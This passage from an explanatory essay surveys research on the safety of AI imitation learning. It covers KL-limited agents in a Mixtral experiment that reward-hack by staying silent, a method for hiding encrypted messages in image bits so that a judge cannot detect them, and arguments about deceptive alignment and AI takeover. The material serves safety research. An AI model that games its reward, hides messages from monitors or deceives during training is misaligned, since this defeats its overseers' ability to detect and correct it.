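4. Once the event happens, an agent can follow the reward-maximizing program at a total KL of about Δ bits, however long it continues.

More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, and that number falls extremely slowly. The theorem describes an idealized imitator that nobody could build, so its relevance to real models depends on how strongly they also tend not to rule out simple behavior.

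Cohen and colleagues tested that with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's part and was also the base policy. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence left room for more replies. Most of the KL came from the first few silences. After that, silence was a very likely continuation and added almost no KL. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to that of the budget-10 agents in 85% of comparisons and to that of the budget-20 agents in 89%.

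These budgets are loose because, by the two-group formula, a total reverse KL of 10 lets an agent always do something that the base policy does in only one conversation in 22,026. With a total of 20, the figure is one in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher stays silent like this in even one real conversation in 22,000, so the agents were probably further from people than from the model of people. Lengthening the conversation with the total budget fixed didn't make silence less frequent, even though the KL per token fell, so they advise developers to monitor the total KL.

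Limiting total variation would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the proxy become more likely, even if the base policy is the demonstrator. With a limit of 1%, the agent can put the full 1% of probability on something the demonstrator would never do, as in the last column of the table of limits.

One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator does, so any agent within a given reverse KL of the imitator is within the same reverse KL of the demonstrator. When the explanations assign different probabilities, the lowest ones add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability.

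The pessimistic imitator's requests for help become rarer over time. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a bound on the reverse KL between this imitator and the demonstrator, but the bound still grows with the length of the run to the power of two-thirds, so a run ten times as long has a bound about 4.6 times as large. Computing the imitator exactly is infeasible, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that several models trained side by side might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

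## Is it safe to reward a machine for passing as a person?

Nobody knows how to write down a distance between two answers to a hard question, or between two designs for a jet engine. For work like this, a designer can use a judge, either a person or a discriminator, and reward the machine when the judge can't tell its work from the demonstrator's. Some AI safety researchers like this target because they think people rarely cause disasters, so a machine that passes as a person should rarely cause them too. But the judge may miss differences that matter, and a machine that can't pass may come closest to passing by doing something useless.

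In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues turn to imitation because specifying a safe goal for a general-purpose machine by hand looks impossibly difficult. The goal might instead be to do what a trusted person would have done, given time to think. In their version of the problem, the machine has a large collection of questions with one person's answers, and has to answer new questions as that person would. They want a statistical guarantee that its answers eventually become reliably good, and a score that rises whenever the imitation improves.

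Under a sound score, perfect imitation does best, but Taylor and colleagues also want imperfect imitations ranked correctly. They aren't sure that imitation can work for the hardest tasks. To imitate an engineer, for example, a machine may need a detailed psychological model of one, which could be much harder to learn than engineering.

### Fooling a judge or predicting the answer

*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on Arbital, a wiki with many essays about AI alignment, compares two objectives. In the first, the machine writes an answer and gets a reward if a judge mistakes it for the person's. This is GAIL's approach applied to human work. In the second, which the page calls *retrodiction*, the machine assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's answer. On average, that score falls as the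 forward KL rises.

A judge can expose some failures that are hard to see in the probability score. Suppose the demonstrator always solves Sudoku puzzles correctly and writes a few comments above each finished grid. The wording of the comments varies so much that even a perfect model of the person has an average loss of 200 nats. A machine imitates the comments perfectly but can't solve the puzzles, so it narrows the ten hardest cells to two candidates each and guesses.

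The guessing adds 10 · log 2, or 6.9 nats, to the loss. A designer who sees a loss of 206.9 can't tell that 200 was possible, because nobody knows how unpredictable the person is. But the machine completes only one grid in 1,024, so a judge who checks the grids would identify its work almost every time, and checking a grid is far easier than solving one. The probability score can still show which of two models is better, since the person's unpredictability affects both equally, but it doesn't show whether either is good.

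Retrodiction also requires more computation. Suppose the person picks two huge prime numbers and writes down only their product. A machine can easily do the same. But to give the person's number the right probability, it must work backwards and recognize which numbers are products of two such primes, which is believed to be very hard. Taylor and colleagues point out that variational autoencoders, one family of probability-based methods, can efficiently imitate only procedures that run backwards as easily as forwards. They ask whether extra information could make other tasks reversible. In this example, it would be enough for the person to write down the primes as well.

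### Hidden content

If the judge understands grammar but not content, the machine learns to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct. A smarter judge would reject the incorrect answers but could still be fooled, because some tricks are easier to perform than to detect. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a machine that writes novels, which could copy an old novel and reword it just enough to defeat a text search. A reader with both books would see the copying at once, but would first have to find the old one.

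In the clearest example, a machine produces pictures of cats. The last binary digit of each pixel's brightness has no visible effect, and in genuine pictures these digits are random. The machine replaces them with a message encrypted with an outsider's public key. Anyone can encrypt with that key, but only the outsider has the private key needed to read the message. To everyone else, the encrypted digits look random, so a judge without the private key can only guess whether a picture contains a message, even if the judge is more intelligent than the machine. The total variation distance between the genuine and the doctored pictures can be close to 1 while the distance the judge measures is 0.

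Arbital lists avoiding this problem as an advantage of retrodiction. Retrodiction does avoid it for a machine that hides a message in every picture. Very few patterns of random digits happen to decrypt to a message, so this machine would give almost every ordinary picture a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite.

However, a machine that hides a message in only 1% of its pictures, and otherwise imitates perfectly, still gives each picture without a message at least 99% of the correct probability. Its loss rises by at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per picture. Nobody would notice this increase if each picture had 1,000 random bits, which alone contribute 693 nats.

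Neither objective rewards the machine for hiding anything. The danger comes from combining imitation with something that does encourage hiding, such as a second reward. Taylor and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with one proposed defense, in which the machine writes a report with each piece of work, such as a list of the books a novel draws on. Training would have to reward an informative report even when it exposes plagiarism and lowers the novel's score. Nobody knows what kind of report would reveal a trick the designer hasn't thought of.

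### The robot that mimics best by failing

Even a perfect judge doesn't solve the problem of a machine that can't do what the demonstrator does. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does.

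Most people would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. Christiano argues that by many natural measures, the best imitation is to fail every time. The numbers mostly bear this out:

| Robot | Judge's best accuracy | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 97.5% | 0.593 | 3.0 |
| Stacks slowly, fails 5% of the time | 97.5% | 0.659 | ∞ |
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 0.693 | ∞ |

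A slow tower can only be the robot's, while a collapse might be the person's, so reverse KL is infinite for any robot that ever succeeds. Forward KL is infinite for all three robots, because none of them stacks the blocks in 3 seconds as the person does. If each robot managed a fast tower by luck once in a million trials, forward KL would also be lowest for the robot that otherwise always fails, at 12.9, compared with 13.1 for the one that fails 5% of the time.

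Christiano also says that constant failure makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the person. That depends on how the designer scores the judge. A judge who sees one trial, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, can be right with probability ½(1 + total variation). The total variation is 0.95 for both of the first two robots, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. But discriminators usually train on log probabilities, which correspond to the Jensen-Shannon column, and by that measure the useless robot is the harder of the two to distinguish from the person.

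With blocks, the result is merely useless. But suppose the demonstrator is a surgeon whose patients die 5% of the time, and the machine can operate successfully only if it works more slowly than the surgeon. By the same measures, the machine would imitate the surgeon best if all its patients died.

A Wasserstein distance can reverse the ranking if the designer knows which differences matter. If the ground cost is 1 between a fast tower and a slow one, and 10 between any tower and a collapse, the robot that always fails is at distance 9.5, the one that fails 5% of the time at 0.95, and the one that never fails at 1.45. The robot that never fails still ranks below the one that sometimes does, because an imitation distance penalizes a robot for being more reliable than its demonstrator. If the ground cost is only the difference in duration, and a failed trial takes 2 seconds, the robot that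 always fails ranks first again, at 0.95 seconds against 6.65 for the one that fails 5% of the time. For answers to open-ended questions, a designer may have no ground cost that separates good near-matches from bad ones.

A judge can also lead a capable machine to focus on the wrong part of the task. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the agent can't learn to do. The judge may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An agent rewarded by this judge tries to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

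### Meeting the machine halfway

Christiano proposes to fix this by changing the demonstration. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the person and the machine each try to pass as the other while the judge tries to tell them apart, but the person must always complete the task. On the block task, the person would slow down to 10 seconds and never let the pile fall. A collapse would then identify the robot, so its best imitation would be to stack slowly every time. In the video game, the human player would stop collecting stars, let the judge retrain, and then do the same with each new cue the judge found.

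The method works only if the person and the machine can do the task in ways the judge can't tell apart. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, they share no way of moving. The person also has to understand the judge well enough to know what to change, which is easy if the judge is a short list of weights but hard if it is a large neural network. An AI assistant might help, for example by steering a game character to wherever the person points.

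Such training takes a lot of human work, so in real use the person would take part only occasionally. The machine proposes an action and usually carries it out. In a few cases, chosen at random or because another system suspects an error, the process pauses and the person produces an action without seeing the machine's. The judge then guesses which action came from the machine. The machine can't tell in advance when this will happen, so it has to choose every action as if it will be tested.

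Christiano sees a safety advantage here because only the person aims at results in the outside world, while the machine aims only to win the guessing game. That advantage still depends on a judge who can recognize success and catastrophe, and hidden messages would be as hard to detect as before.

Another option is to compare only the aspects of behavior that matter. If the judge sees only a photograph of the finished blocks, it can't tell how fast the robot worked, and the slow robot that fails 5% of the time becomes a perfect match. Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* gives the example of a machine that reproduces only the average and spread of the numbers a person would write down. It doesn't settle whether this approach is safe, because a machine may be acting dangerously wherever it doesn't do the task as a person would. For example, the robot could sweep everything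 else off the table, and a judge who saw only the photograph wouldn't notice.

### Would a good imitator cause a catastrophe?

Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that the agent will do only what its user would do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a narrower claim, that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A machine that did both would be easy to tell apart from any person, which would make it a very poor imitator, and an advanced imitator should be a good one.

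Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. Most describe a part of the imitator that pursues its own goal and takes over the rest. Three of the replies seem strongest.

Cohen and Hutter attribute to David Krueger the argument that "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might settle on ruthless planning. They reply that the learner has to explain all its data. In the data, people are careful, lazy or mistaken, but no one seizes the world to make sure a task gets done. A theory in which people act like people except in a few contexts, where they plan perfectly, is more complicated than one without the exceptions.

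Another argument, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a machine that can imitate a person making plans must contain a planner, which might discover that controlling people would help. The reply is that a planner needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and the imitator supplies these only to work out what a person would do. If the imitated person is planning to buy computers, the planner may list emails to send, but listing them does not send them. The planner also has to reproduce only human planning, which rarely looks for the best possible plan.

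In the *deceptive alignment* argument, the imitator contains a goal-directed part that behaves well during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal once people start using the machine. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original argument, by Hubinger and colleagues, used examples from reinforcement learning. In an imitator, some other part must already compute what a person would do, so the deceptive part only approves the result during training, and a fixed "yes" would do that equally well. Training adjusts every part to improve the predictions, so it should gradually turn the deceptive part into something more useful.

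Cohen and Hutter don't regard this last reply as decisive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the same parameters both predict people and pursue the hidden goal, training can't replace one without affecting the other, although they expect the unused ability to fade even then. They show that training pushes against a deceptive part of the network, but not how quickly it would remove one.

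### What the argument assumes

Training compares whole distributions of behavior, whereas the main argument is about a single catastrophe, which would certainly look unlike anything a person has done. An imitator that causes a catastrophe once in a million runs, and is otherwise perfect, has a total variation distance of 0.000001 from the demonstrator. Even an ideal judge would identify it from a single run only 50.00005% of the time. A good imitator will therefore rarely cause a catastrophe, but how rarely depends on how good the imitation is and how often people use the machine.

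Under the theorem of Cohen and colleagues from the previous section, if the reward-seeking program in the proof is 20 bits longer than an honest one, an imitator with no other reward would follow it roughly one time in a million. An agent that also earns the reward can seek out this rare behavior, which makes it likely. The two papers, which share Cohen and Hutter as authors, are compatible because they concern different kinds of agent.

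Recordings of ordinary life contain nobody who could have taken control of humanity at will, so the fact that no person has done so may partly reflect a lack of ability. Cohen and Hutter's argument is stronger for an imitator with roughly human abilities than for one that suddenly finds taking control easy, because the more capable imitator has to guess what a person would do in a situation no person has been in. Christiano suggests going beyond human ability by imitating a person who works with AI assistants, but the record of what people have done is then less of a guide to what the demonstrator would do.

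A stronger guarantee would require something like the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which asks for help. In a simulated test, it imitated a travel agent choosing restaurants for three clients who would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 possible versions of the travel agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help with an average of 487 of roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit.

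With these settings, and if all the versions start equally likely, the paper's theorems guarantee that any event the demonstrator would never cause has at most about a five in a billion chance of happening. For events the demonstrator would cause only very rarely, the limit is useless, because it doesn't fall below 100% unless the demonstrator's own chance of causing them is below e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the versions considered. That was easy to arrange in the test, but according to the paper it is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will be wrong somewhere.

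Finally, the learner must do nothing but imitate. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term to maximize a reward, without placing the same burden on imitators. The leading language models first learn to imitate human text and then train further by reinforcement learning, so the case for safety covers the first stage of their training but not the finished model.
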